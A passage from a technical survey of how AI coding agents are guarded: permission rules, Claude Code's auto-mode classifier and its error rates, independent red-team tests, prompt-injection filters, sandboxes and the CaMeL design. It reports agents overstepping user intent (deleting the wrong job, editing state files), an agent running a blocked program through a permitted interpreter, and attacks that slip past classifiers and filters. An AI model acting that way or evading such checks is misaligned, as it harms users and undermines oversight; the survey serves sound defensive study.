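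The announcement doesn't state what the 5% and 43% are percentages of. If they refer to all active users, about 97% (48 out of 49.5) of those who had written a rule had written one that permits almost anything. If they refer only to the people who had written rules, the share is just under half. Either way, the percentages are of people, not rules, so many of these users may have careful rules as well. The careful rules don't help much, though, because one broad allow rule lets a command through unless an ask or deny rule also matches it.

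Anthropic published these figures to argue that an automated reviewer should replace most approval requests, so it had a reason to choose striking ones. Still, they describe what people put in their settings, which is better evidence than self-reports. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. When Claude Code uses its automated reviewer, it ignores allow rules this broad, because commands that match them would otherwise skip the review.

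Broad rules spare developers from repeated approvals. A developer whose agent runs Python scripts all day can either approve each one or allow Python once. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 research systems and proposals for letting users control an agent's permissions, and examined five commercial agents. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) summarises its findings as showing that users often have to choose between repeated approval and an automated review they can't inspect. A permission granted in advance may also not fit a later situation.

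Better tools can make narrow rules easier to write. When a user approves `git status && npm test` and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule for `npm test` alone, since `git status` only reads and needs no approval. It offers this choice only if the approval request can show everything the new rule would permit. Codex lets rule writers add examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, and checks them when it loads the rule. This catches a mistaken pattern before the agent relies on it, but it doesn't protect a user who deliberately allows everything.

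### Written instructions that no rule can enforce

Many developers also write security rules in plain language. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md, where a project's developers tell the model how to work. These instructions influence what the model tries to do, but Claude Code doesn't enforce them. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, measured how many of these instructions a built-in control could enforce.

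Yan collected CLAUDE.md files from 481 public projects and extracted 4,661 lines or sentences containing words such as "never" or "must". A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and compared each with Claude Code's documented controls, such as deny rules and sandbox settings. A control counted as a match only if it covered the whole instruction, including any condition, without also blocking many safe actions. Two security practitioners then labelled a sample of 180 passages without seeing the model's answers or each other's.

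| Instruction | Can a built-in control enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Do not run `rails credentials` | Yes, a deny rule can block the command |
| Commit and push only when asked | Yes, an ask rule can cover the git commands |
| Never commit secrets or tokens | No, because no control reads the content of a commit |
| Run `npm publish` only when cutting a release | No, because a rule can't tell whether this is a release |

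By the strictest standard, a built-in control could enforce only 4.4% of the security rules. One practitioner's looser labels put the share at 14.3%, and the language model's labels alone put it at 16.6%. The strict figure is the most credible because the two practitioners agreed on 111 of the 115 passages that both considered security rules, and they confirmed only about a third of the model's matches. The model tended to count any instruction that mentioned a command as enforceable, even if a rule for that command would have ignored the instruction's condition.

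The study drew its files from GitHub's search, which returns at most 1,000 results, and 58% of the projects with security rules had no stars, GitHub's sign of popularity. An audit of 50 complete files showed that the extraction had found only about two-thirds of their security rules. When Yan repeated the classification on a second collection, the model found a match for 25.1%, but nobody checked those answers by hand.

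A missing match also doesn't prove that a project is unprotected. Its developers may have written a hook, or a separate program may scan each commit for passwords. Yan is concerned that the file doesn't show which instructions have such protection, because "never" sounds equally firm in all of them.

The low figure shows that a command list can express little of what a developer intends. Most of the instructions depend on what a file contains, why the agent is acting or who has agreed to the action.

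### Forbidding the known or permitting the known

Firewall administrators have long chosen between default permit, which lets through everything no rule forbids, and default deny, which blocks everything no rule allows. Scarfone and Hoffman recommend default deny. It is practical for a firewall because most servers offer a few services that seldom change. The administrator of a web server, for example, can open two ports and close the rest.

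A coding agent may need dozens of programs in one afternoon and different ones the next day. Strict default deny would keep stopping it, so many agents ask the user before running an unlisted command. This is default deny with a person making exceptions, which a firewall can't offer because it can't hold every unfamiliar packet until someone has looked at it. If the user then allows an interpreter, the agent is in effect back to default permit. OpenCode starts from default permit inside the project folder, and Barbaste and colleagues found no list of dangerous commands built into the agent.

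Default deny suits jobs with predictable commands. Claude Code has a mode that refuses any call it would otherwise ask the user to approve. A job that runs a project's tests every night could use this mode with a short allowlist, like the one in a web server's firewall. Allowing only the test command wouldn't make the tests safe, though, because they can contain any code.

Lists also work better when they cover tools instead of commands. An agent has a limited number of tools, each with a fixed name, so a rule about a tool resembles a firewall rule about a port. If a user denies an entire tool, Claude Code removes it from the model's context, and the model can't call it. But an agent that still has a shell can probably do much of what the removed tool did.

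### A cheap guard against accidents

Anthropic says a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes, and warns that the rule "isn't a security boundary". It recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold however the command is written. *Sandboxing*, from the maker of the code editor Zed, similarly argues that tool permissions are of limited use when an agent tries to run a complicated script.

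But most harmful commands can occur without an attacker. An agent may publish unfinished work or delete the wrong folder because it has misunderstood the task. It then has no reason to disguise the command and will probably write it in the usual form, which a deny rule covers. The gaps that make a denylist weak against an attacker therefore matter much less for such mistakes.

A rule that blocks a command takes one line, gives the same result every time and needs no second model. It causes few false positives if the project never needs that command. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a built-in setting of this kind, which stops the agent from deleting files automatically, even in a mode that would otherwise run the command without asking.

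An agent whose command is refused may look for another way to finish its task and find a command that does the same damage. To address this, OpenAI lets the writer of a rule attach a reason and suggest an alternative, which Codex can include in the refusal. For instance, the writer of a rule against `git push` could suggest that the agent leave its changes in a local branch for a person to review. This gives a cooperative agent a safe way to continue, but it does not stop an agent that is following an attacker's instructions.

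## A language model as the judge of tool calls

A command list can't check whether the user asked for an action, but a language model can compare the agent's command with the user's request. Claude Code has had such a guard since March 2026 in auto mode, where a language model reviews the actions that would otherwise wait for the user's approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in it.

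Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it goes further than the user wanted, misjudges what an action will affect, follows a prompt injection, or pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned auto mode for the first two, because it had examples from its own staff. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have been somebody else's.

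### What the classifier receives

Auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers:

1. Calls that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do calls that match the user's narrower allow rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can review and undo them later.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, the language model that acts as the guard. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

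The classifier follows a written prompt with more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion, sending internal data to outsiders and switching off logs, along with a few exceptions. Under the prompt, an action counts as authorized only if the user's words cover it, so "can we fix this?" doesn't authorize a fix. Users can add rules and list the services they trust.

The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs only yes or no, without reasoning, and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the same input and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

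Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes everything else the agent wrote, because the agent might talk the classifier into approving something. It also removes all tool results, because prompt injections arrive in them. A separate program scans the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to suspicious ones. In Anthropic's tests, putting the removed text back made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorized. Leaving out the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

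Network monitors improved when they had more facts about the computers receiving the traffic, but any extra text shown to a language model classifier is also a way for an attacker to influence its verdict. Without that text, the classifier can't check where a tool call's arguments came from. If the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a search result or made it up.

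### Actions spread over several calls

An agent can write a script with one tool call and run it with another. The second call may contain only the script's name, so a guard that judges each call separately finds nothing wrong with it. The products that Ptacek and Newsham tested in 1998 missed fragmented attacks for much the same reason.

Auto mode does something similar to reassembly. Its classifier receives the earlier calls as well as the current one, and is prompted to judge what an action will really do. If the agent writes a file and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the file's contents. It treats a chain of commands joined by `&&` as one action. If a script builds a shell command out of parts, it evaluates the finished command.

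IP fragments carry numbers that show how to join them, but a tool call includes nothing that shows which earlier calls belong with it, so the classifier has to infer this. Some of those earlier calls may also be missing.

One problem is that the classifier considers edits inside the project only as background to a later command, so it never judges an edit that does harm by itself. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks in running software systems. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits inside the project. When the usual clean-up command wasn't available, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state instead.

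The agent may also run a file that it didn't write. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which removes old build files by following instructions stored in the project. The same command may delete only build files in one project but also delete the source code in another. Even if the agent has read the instructions, the harness removes that tool result from the judge's input. The judge therefore misses part of what will run, as a network monitor does when some of a packet's fragments never pass it.

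Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Under auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers then replaced the classifier with their own guard, Caper. It saves the state of the agent's isolated environment, runs the command there without network access, and gives a language model a short report of what happened. If the model flags the command as harmful, Caper restores the saved state. With Caper, 6.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Caper blocked 2.0% of the harmless twins, compared with 3.9% for auto mode.

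The classifier in this test ran on an OpenAI model and the agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, so 62.7% isn't the rate for Anthropic's shipped product. But both guards used the same models, so the gap between them is good evidence that the missing information matters. Observing the effects worked better than predicting them. When the reviewing model predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to, it prevented at least as much harm as when it observed them, but it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

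Caper keeps the result of the run it examined, so nothing can change between the check and the use. Caper can still miss harm that a program delays until later or hides when it detects a test environment. Neither benchmark that Wu and colleagues used included an attacker who tries this.

An agent can also hand part of its work to a second agent, which receives the first agent's instructions as if they came from a user, so everything the first agent asks for looks authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the handover, while the user's real request is still available for comparison. It also reviews the second agent's actions at the end, but this check only adds a warning.

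### The error rates from March

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic staff | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage flags, but also about 11% of the overeager ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's prompt but found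 no version whose benefits outweighed its side effects.

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so it may lack the kinds of dangerous actions that people tend to overlook.

### How many blocks are justified

These error rates don't show how often a block is correct, because that also depends on how common dangerous actions are. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates this with a medical test. Suppose the test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Somebody who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber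 the true positives. Most people guess much higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

For an IDS, let I be an intrusion and A an alarm. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are genuine:

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I)]

P(I) is the share of events that belong to an intrusion, P(A|I) is the detection rate and P(A|not I) is the false positive rate. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them caused by intrusions, so P(I) is 0.00002. If the IDS detected every intrusion and had a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that people would then ignore the alarms.

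The same calculation works for auto mode. Suppose 1 tool call in 10,000 is dangerous, and apply the March figures of 0.4% false positives and 17% false negatives to a million calls:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless calls | about 4,000 | about 995,900 | 999,900 |

Only 83 of about 4,083 blocks, or 2%, are justified. Catching all 100 dangerous calls would raise this to 2.4%. For half of the blocks to be justified, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 12,000. The result depends heavily on the assumed base rate. If 1 call in 1,000 were dangerous, 17% of blocks would be justified.

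False positives can also make a guard look more effective than it is. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is effective. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one block. False positives alone could therefore account for the figure.

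### Why a wrong block costs less than a false alarm

An IDS alarm takes up a person's time, and Axelsson worried mainly that the person would learn to ignore alarms. When auto mode blocks a call, it instead tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer way rather than get around the restriction. The agent usually finds one, so a false positive usually leads to just one extra attempt. The agent can't ignore blocks, because the harness enforces them.

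A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, it takes about 5,000 harmless calls on average to reach twenty blocks. A guard can therefore be useful even if 98% of its blocks are mistaken, whereas an alarm with the same record would be useless.

The drawback is that an agent can also retry a dangerous action. If the classifier missed 17% of attempts at random, an agent that kept trying until its third block would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the classifier tends to give similar actions the same verdict and a cooperative agent changes its approach. An agent under an attacker's influence may retry the same action, so the limit on blocks matters for security. If the agent reaches that limit and no user is present to take over, the harness ends the session.

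### Whether people would do better

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of requests if 1 in 10,000 were dangerous.

An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands.

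The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them, and it closely resembles what Axelsson predicted for IDS operators. The classifier's rate stayed about the same. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed, so having them review everything as well would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

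The testers had nothing at stake, though, and a developer working on a live database might read more carefully. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people pay attention when a question matters. The commands in the experiment were also clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier's known weakness is with cases where it is unclear whether the user consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

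Anthropic also had a language model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode themselves and may have used the two modes for different work.

### Tests by outsiders

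Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic to find attacks that the classifier missed. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful attacks. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Whether a repository is public matters because the same upload can be routine or a leak, depending on who can read the destination.

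Apollo then ran a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, misses fell from 12% to 7%. Since the second set was held out, the result is good evidence that facts about the environment help a guard, as they helped network monitors. Anthropic doesn't report whether the changes also caused more false positives.

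A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection at Anthropic's request. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode was 0.09%, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The programmer Willison (2026) welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation. The same test is more informative about OpenAI's Codex, which also has an automatic reviewer. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with the reviewer, compared with 19.03% when the model had full access.

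In April, Ji and colleagues, working without Anthropic's involvement, tested auto mode on tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits were not, such as which systems the agent could touch. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, compared with the 17% Anthropic reported. Leaving out the file edits that never reach the classifier, it missed 70.3% and blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure to the kind of task, which is plausible because they deliberately concentrated on unclear consent, where Anthropic had found most of its misses. Their test also predates the August improvements.

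Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measured what a guard would allow, whether or not the agent tried it. They took the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, generated calls that each task didn't need, and weighted them by the harm they could do. Auto mode would have allowed 30% of this unneeded access, and four research guards would have allowed between 8% and 13%. A list of the tools each task needs, with no limits on their arguments, would have allowed 36%.

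But auto mode caused much less disruption. It refused at most 2.5% of the calls authorized for a task and lowered the share of completed tasks by 3.4 percentage points. AC4A, one of the research guards, lowered it by 35 points with the same deciding model. Auto mode is designed to block dangerous actions, not unnecessary ones, so some of the 30% is by design. But an attacker can still use the open permission later. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the test with identical input, about 5% of auto mode's decisions changed, which can't happen with a fixed rule.

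*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, August 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode that he says worked 80% of the time. It also reports that in a few runs the classifier blocked Claude's attempt to stop the harmful program.

### Filters that rewrite what passes between agent and tool

Auto mode either allows a call or blocks it. *Indirect Prompt Injections: Are Firewalls All You Need, or Stronger Benchmarks?* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tests two filters that rewrite text instead. Both are language models that are given the user's task. The Minimizer removes private or unnecessary data from a tool call's arguments before the tool runs. The Sanitizer rewrites the tool's result to remove any hidden instructions, so it works like a normalizer for text.

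With GPT-4o as the agent, the filters had these results on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% |
| Minimizer | 18.2% | 70.0% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 74.1% |
| Both | 0% | 58.4% |

The Minimizer sometimes removed data that the task needed, and it added no measurable protection once the Sanitizer was in place. The Sanitizer also stopped every attack on a version of τ-bench with added attacks, and nearly every attack on the InjecAgent benchmark. On Agent Security Bench, 16.3% of attacks still succeeded, so the abstract's claim of perfect security on all four benchmarks is too strong. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the benchmark, which counts any use of an attacker's tool as a successful attack, even if the tool does nothing harmful.

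They concluded that the benchmarks were too easy for such scores to mean much. They also found errors in how the benchmarks measured success:

- In AgentDojo, an injection sometimes replaced content that the task needed, such as the amounts on a bill. The agent then failed the task even if it ignored the attack.
- Agent Security Bench added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection by force. When the agent could choose freely, the success rate of attacks on an undefended agent fell from over 70% to about 9%.
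- InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent completes its task, so a filter that deleted everything would get a perfect score.

Most of the attacks also relied on fixed phrases and formatting that a language model easily recognises. Bhagwatkar and colleagues therefore tried stronger attacks in stages. In the last stage, a language model that knew about the defence revised its attacks up to ten times. On one part of AgentDojo, the Sanitizer's failure rate rose from 0% to 30%. PromptArmor, a competing filter, failed 75.5% of the time.

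The 2001 traffic normalizer applied fixed rules to packet headers, so the wording of a message couldn't affect it. The Sanitizer has to interpret hostile text to remove it, and an attacker can write that text to deceive the Sanitizer.

### Why machine learning disappointed in intrusion detection

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why machine learning had succeeded at tasks such as recommending products but was rarely used in practice to detect intrusions. Most of the research they discussed used anomaly detection, in which a program learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything unusual. They gave five reasons for the disappointing results, and language models have changed some of them more than others.

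The first was that errors can do serious harm. A bad product recommendation does little damage, but a false alarm wastes an analyst's time and a missed attack can be disastrous. Auto mode has made false alarms much less disruptive by returning them to the agent, but a missed attack is as harmful as ever.

Sommer and Paxson also pointed to a shortage of training data, since organisations rarely share their traffic and real attacks are hard to collect. A language model can follow a written rule without learning it from labelled attacks, so the shortage matters less for building a guard. It still limits testing, and Anthropic had only 52 overeager actions in its test set.

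Another difficulty was that unusual events are not always harmful. An anomaly detector could report that a transfer was unusually large, but an analyst had to find out whether the organisation's policy allowed it. Language models have helped more with this difficulty than with the others. The classifier starts from a policy and can explain how a blocked call violates it, although it often misjudges what the user has agreed to.

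Normal network traffic also varied so much that a program could hardly learn what was normal. The classifier doesn't need a statistical model of normal behaviour, but the variety of users and tasks still affects it. It missed 17% of Anthropic's examples and 81% on the tasks that Ji and colleagues wrote, so a team can't use either figure to predict how it will perform for them.

The last reason, the difficulty of sound evaluation, applies almost unchanged. In 2010 researchers still relied on public collections of simulated traffic from the late 1990s, whose attacks were long out of date. Agent benchmarks become outdated even faster. Sharma and colleagues tried an attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark released only two years earlier, but it no longer worked on their agent even without a guard, so they couldn't measure how many attacks each guard stopped.

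## Limiting what a tool call can do instead of reading it

Every guard that reads tool calls can misjudge one. Another approach is to restrict what a call can do, so that a misjudged call causes less harm. Network defenders took a related approach in the 1990s, when encryption began to hide traffic from the filters it passed through.

### Encryption and distributed firewalls

If the two ends of a connection encrypt their traffic, a firewall between them can still read the addresses on each packet. It can't search the content for attacks unless it has the key or one end lets it decrypt the traffic. The same limit applies to a gateway between an agent and a tool when the tool call is encrypted.

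Bellovin's *Distributed Firewalls* (1999) listed encryption among several threats to the conventional firewall. Another was that a firewall relies on everyone inside the network being trustworthy, although employees had begun working from home and outside companies were connecting to internal networks. Bellovin disagreed with people who thought firewalls were obsolete, because most security problems came from faulty programs, which encryption doesn't repair. He proposed that each machine enforce the rules itself. An administrator would still write one policy for the whole organisation, and management software would send it to every machine. Machines would identify each other by certificates, which are digital proofs of identity, instead of by their place in the network.

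A conventional firewall, for example, lets outside email reach only a designated gateway, but any machine inside the network can connect to any other machine's mail program. In a distributed firewall, every other machine accepts mail connections only from the gateway. An attacker who has taken over one office computer therefore can't exploit a flaw in the mail program on another.

Filtering on the receiving machine also gives the filter information that would be unavailable or uncertain elsewhere in the network path. It can check decrypted content and reassembled fragments, and whether the machine is waiting for a reply. Because the filter runs on the machine that receives the packet, the two are much less likely to interpret it differently. However, the administrator loses a central view of the traffic. Bellovin expected intrusion detection to become somewhat harder, because every machine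 would have to report what it detected.

### Why a limit doesn't depend on reading the call correctly

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and programs a process can reach, so it can work without most of the message-by-message checks that a distributed firewall still needs.

Suppose an agent may change files only in its project folder. It could try to delete a file elsewhere with a shell command, a Python script or a program it has just compiled. A guard would have to recognise each of these as a deletion, but the sandbox doesn't have to, because all three end in a request to the kernel, which refuses to change anything outside the folder. The kernel does interpret the file path, but it uses the same interpretation to check the request and carry it out. Rashidi points out that an attacker gains nothing by taking control of a model if the system around it refuses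 the action regardless of the model's intent.

The drawback of a sandbox is that it applies the same limits whatever the reason for a call, so it blocks a deletion the user asked for as well as one an attacker wants.

### Six coding agents with their protections on and off

In October 2026 Zhu and colleagues measured both effects with HarnessSecurity-Bench. It contains 23 coding tasks, which they ran in six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. All 2,500 trials used the same model, GLM-5.2, so differences between the harnesses don't come from the model.

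Each task has an honest request from the user and a working environment that contains misleading material. In one task, the user asks for a program that retries failed jobs, and the maintenance notes falsely say that emptying the job queue is necessary. After each trial, one set of automatic checks tested whether the agent had done what the user asked, and another tested whether the attack had taken effect, for example whether a protected file had changed or a secret had reached the attacker's server. An agent that said it refused but carried out the action anyway would still fail.

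The table gives the share of checks that found a successful attack or a completed requirement, with each setting off and then on.

| Setting | Attack success, off → on | Task success, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Command allowlist | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
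| Command denylist | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Restriction to certain file paths | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |

Attack success rises when automatic approval is on, because automatic approval removes a protection. When it was off, a second language model reviewed the permission requests, so the 29.2% would probably be different if people reviewed them.

Network isolation lowered task success by 24.5 points and read-only mode lowered it by 34.0 points, almost entirely because these settings made some requirements impossible to meet. Of the 162 checks lost to network isolation, 161 required a network connection. In one task, the agent had to install a software package from an online registry, and the installation also triggered a hidden program that sent data to the attacker. Blocking the network prevented Claude Code from installing the package and also prevented the data theft.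 A list of permitted domains that included the registry but not the attacker's server would probably have allowed the installation and still blocked the theft.

The denylist improved task success because some attacks also made the user's task fail. In several trials, the agent had copied a secret key into a report the user wanted, which made the report invalid.

Only the change within a row of the table is meaningful. The starting figures differ because each setting had its own two to four tasks, with their own attacks, and some settings could be compared in only four harnesses. The table therefore doesn't show that a denylist is better than an allowlist. The attacks stayed the same whether a setting was on or off, so nobody was trying to get around the denylist, and the result doesn't contradict Chen and Lin's finding that most denylists have gaps.

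An allowlist can also leave open other ways to run a blocked program. In one trial, Qwen Code blocked a checking program that wasn't on its allowlist, and the agent then ran the same program through a permitted interpreter. The agent had already finished the user's task and didn't need the program.

The effect of the path restriction depends heavily on its implementation, so two products can advertise the same protection and differ completely in what it stops. The restriction reduced attack success from 100% to zero in Codex and from 90% to zero in gptme, but it made no difference in Claude Code and almost none in Qwen Code.

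### How a sandbox restricts files and networks

Zhu and colleagues list three sandbox modes for Codex. In the strictest, the agent can't write to files. In the middle one, it can write to the project folder and read most other files, and a separate setting controls network access. The third removes the restrictions.

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, explain in detail how to enforce such limits on Linux. They built Boundary-Bench, which tests coding agents under restrictions that companies commonly impose. Its strictest policy has three parts:

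- **Files:** The operating system makes its own folders read-only. The agent can write to the project folder, temporary folders and a few folders that its harness needs.
- **Network:** All traffic has to go through a proxy that the agent can't reconfigure. The proxy permits 205 domains, a list adapted from the default one for Claude Code on the web, plus the server that provides the model. It also checks the numeric address behind each name, so a permitted name can't lead into a private network.
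- **Rights:** The agent runs as an ordinary user and can't become an administrator.

Every program the agent starts inherits these limits, so a script can do no more than the agent itself. Before each run, a set of probes tests the restrictions, and the run doesn't start if any probe gets past them.

### What a sandbox can't stop

A list of allowed domains controls which servers an agent can contact but not what it sends them. If the list includes a site for sharing code, an agent can download a library from it and may also be able to publish a secret there. In an example from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), an attacker directs an agent that has permission to send email to include confidential data in a plausible message. Since Codex's middle mode and Boundary-Bench both leave most files readable, an agent running under either may well be able to read such data.

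A sandbox around the agent also has little control over tools on other machines. When an airline's agent cancels a customer's booking, the change happens on the booking server. The sandbox can allow or block contact with that server, but it can't distinguish the customer's booking from a stranger's. The airline could instead give the agent a login that works only for that customer's bookings. The server would then refuse to cancel a stranger's booking, however the agent phrased the call.

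Sandboxes are software and can have flaws too. Rashidi describes a 2024 flaw in runc, the container runtime, that let a program inside a container reach files on the host machine. The survey also cites a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited known kinds of container weakness. According to Zhu and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in July 2026 that network isolation had failed during their own cybersecurity tests. A company that relies on a sandbox still has to update and test it.

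### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading anything untrusted

Google DeepMind researchers proposed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025 to limit what untrusted text can do to an agent's plan. It builds on Willison's 2023 idea of dividing the work between two language models so that the one in charge never reads anything an outsider might have written.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a user who wants to tell Bob about a meeting. Bob's email address is somewhere in a chat channel.

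1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him "Meeting at 3pm".
2. An interpreter, an ordinary program, runs the first step and stores the chat messages in a variable. The planning model never sees them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address. The interpreter stores that too.
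4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with who may read it. A value computed from others keeps their labels, so the address still counts as untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small function that somebody has written for that tool. The policy receives the arguments and their labels and allows or denies the call.

Suppose an attacker's message in the channel tells agents to forward private files. The message may mislead the second model, but that model can only return an address. The planning model has already written the program, so the attacker can't add a step that forwards files, even if CaMeL doesn't recognise the message as an attack.

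The attacker might still get the second model to return the wrong address, and the plan would then send the message to a stranger. The labels and policies are meant to prevent this. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a policy that forbids sending a direct message to an untrusted recipient. It would block the misdirected message but also the legitimate one, because Bob's real address comes from the same channel. The operator would have to accept the risk, ask the user to confirm the address, or get it from a trusted directory.

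The labels record where an argument came from, which is information that auto mode's classifier lacks. But CaMeL assumes that the user is honest. If an airline customer asks to cancel a stranger's booking, the plan will include the cancellation, and only a policy can stop it. Tallam and Miller add that an organisation with hundreds of tools needs a policy for each, and that those policies easily become inconsistent.

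*CaMeLoT* moves some of the checks to before any tool runs. It translates the finished plan into a model of all the paths the plan could take, then checks those paths against rules that cover the whole plan, such as "never disconnect a computer without approval". If a path breaks a rule, the planning model is shown that path and can revise the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

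### How well CaMeL works and what it costs

Several groups have run CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* (2026), using the small model GPT-4o-mini, also reports no successful attacks, with 30% of tasks completed, less than half the rate without a defence. These two groups were proposing rival defences, so they had little reason to tune CaMeL. Tallam and Miller cite a completion rate of 67% from CaMeL's original evaluation.

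CaMeL also uses more computation. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the median task needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as it did without a defence.

The planning model fails some tasks because it has to write a program for data it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent reads a tool's output before deciding what to do with it, but CaMeL's planner must know the output's format in advance, so *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adds a description of the format to every tool. The method can't handle some tasks at all. If a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email, the planner isn't allowed to read the text that contains the necessary steps.

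CaMeL lowers task success less when the models are stronger. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with five models of different strength, in systems where one agent hands work to others. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

They measured security on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, and left out the policies to test the fixed plan alone. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack even without CaMeL, which suggests the attacks were no longer very demanding. The better argument for CaMeL is that its design prevents new steps, however persuasive the injected text is.

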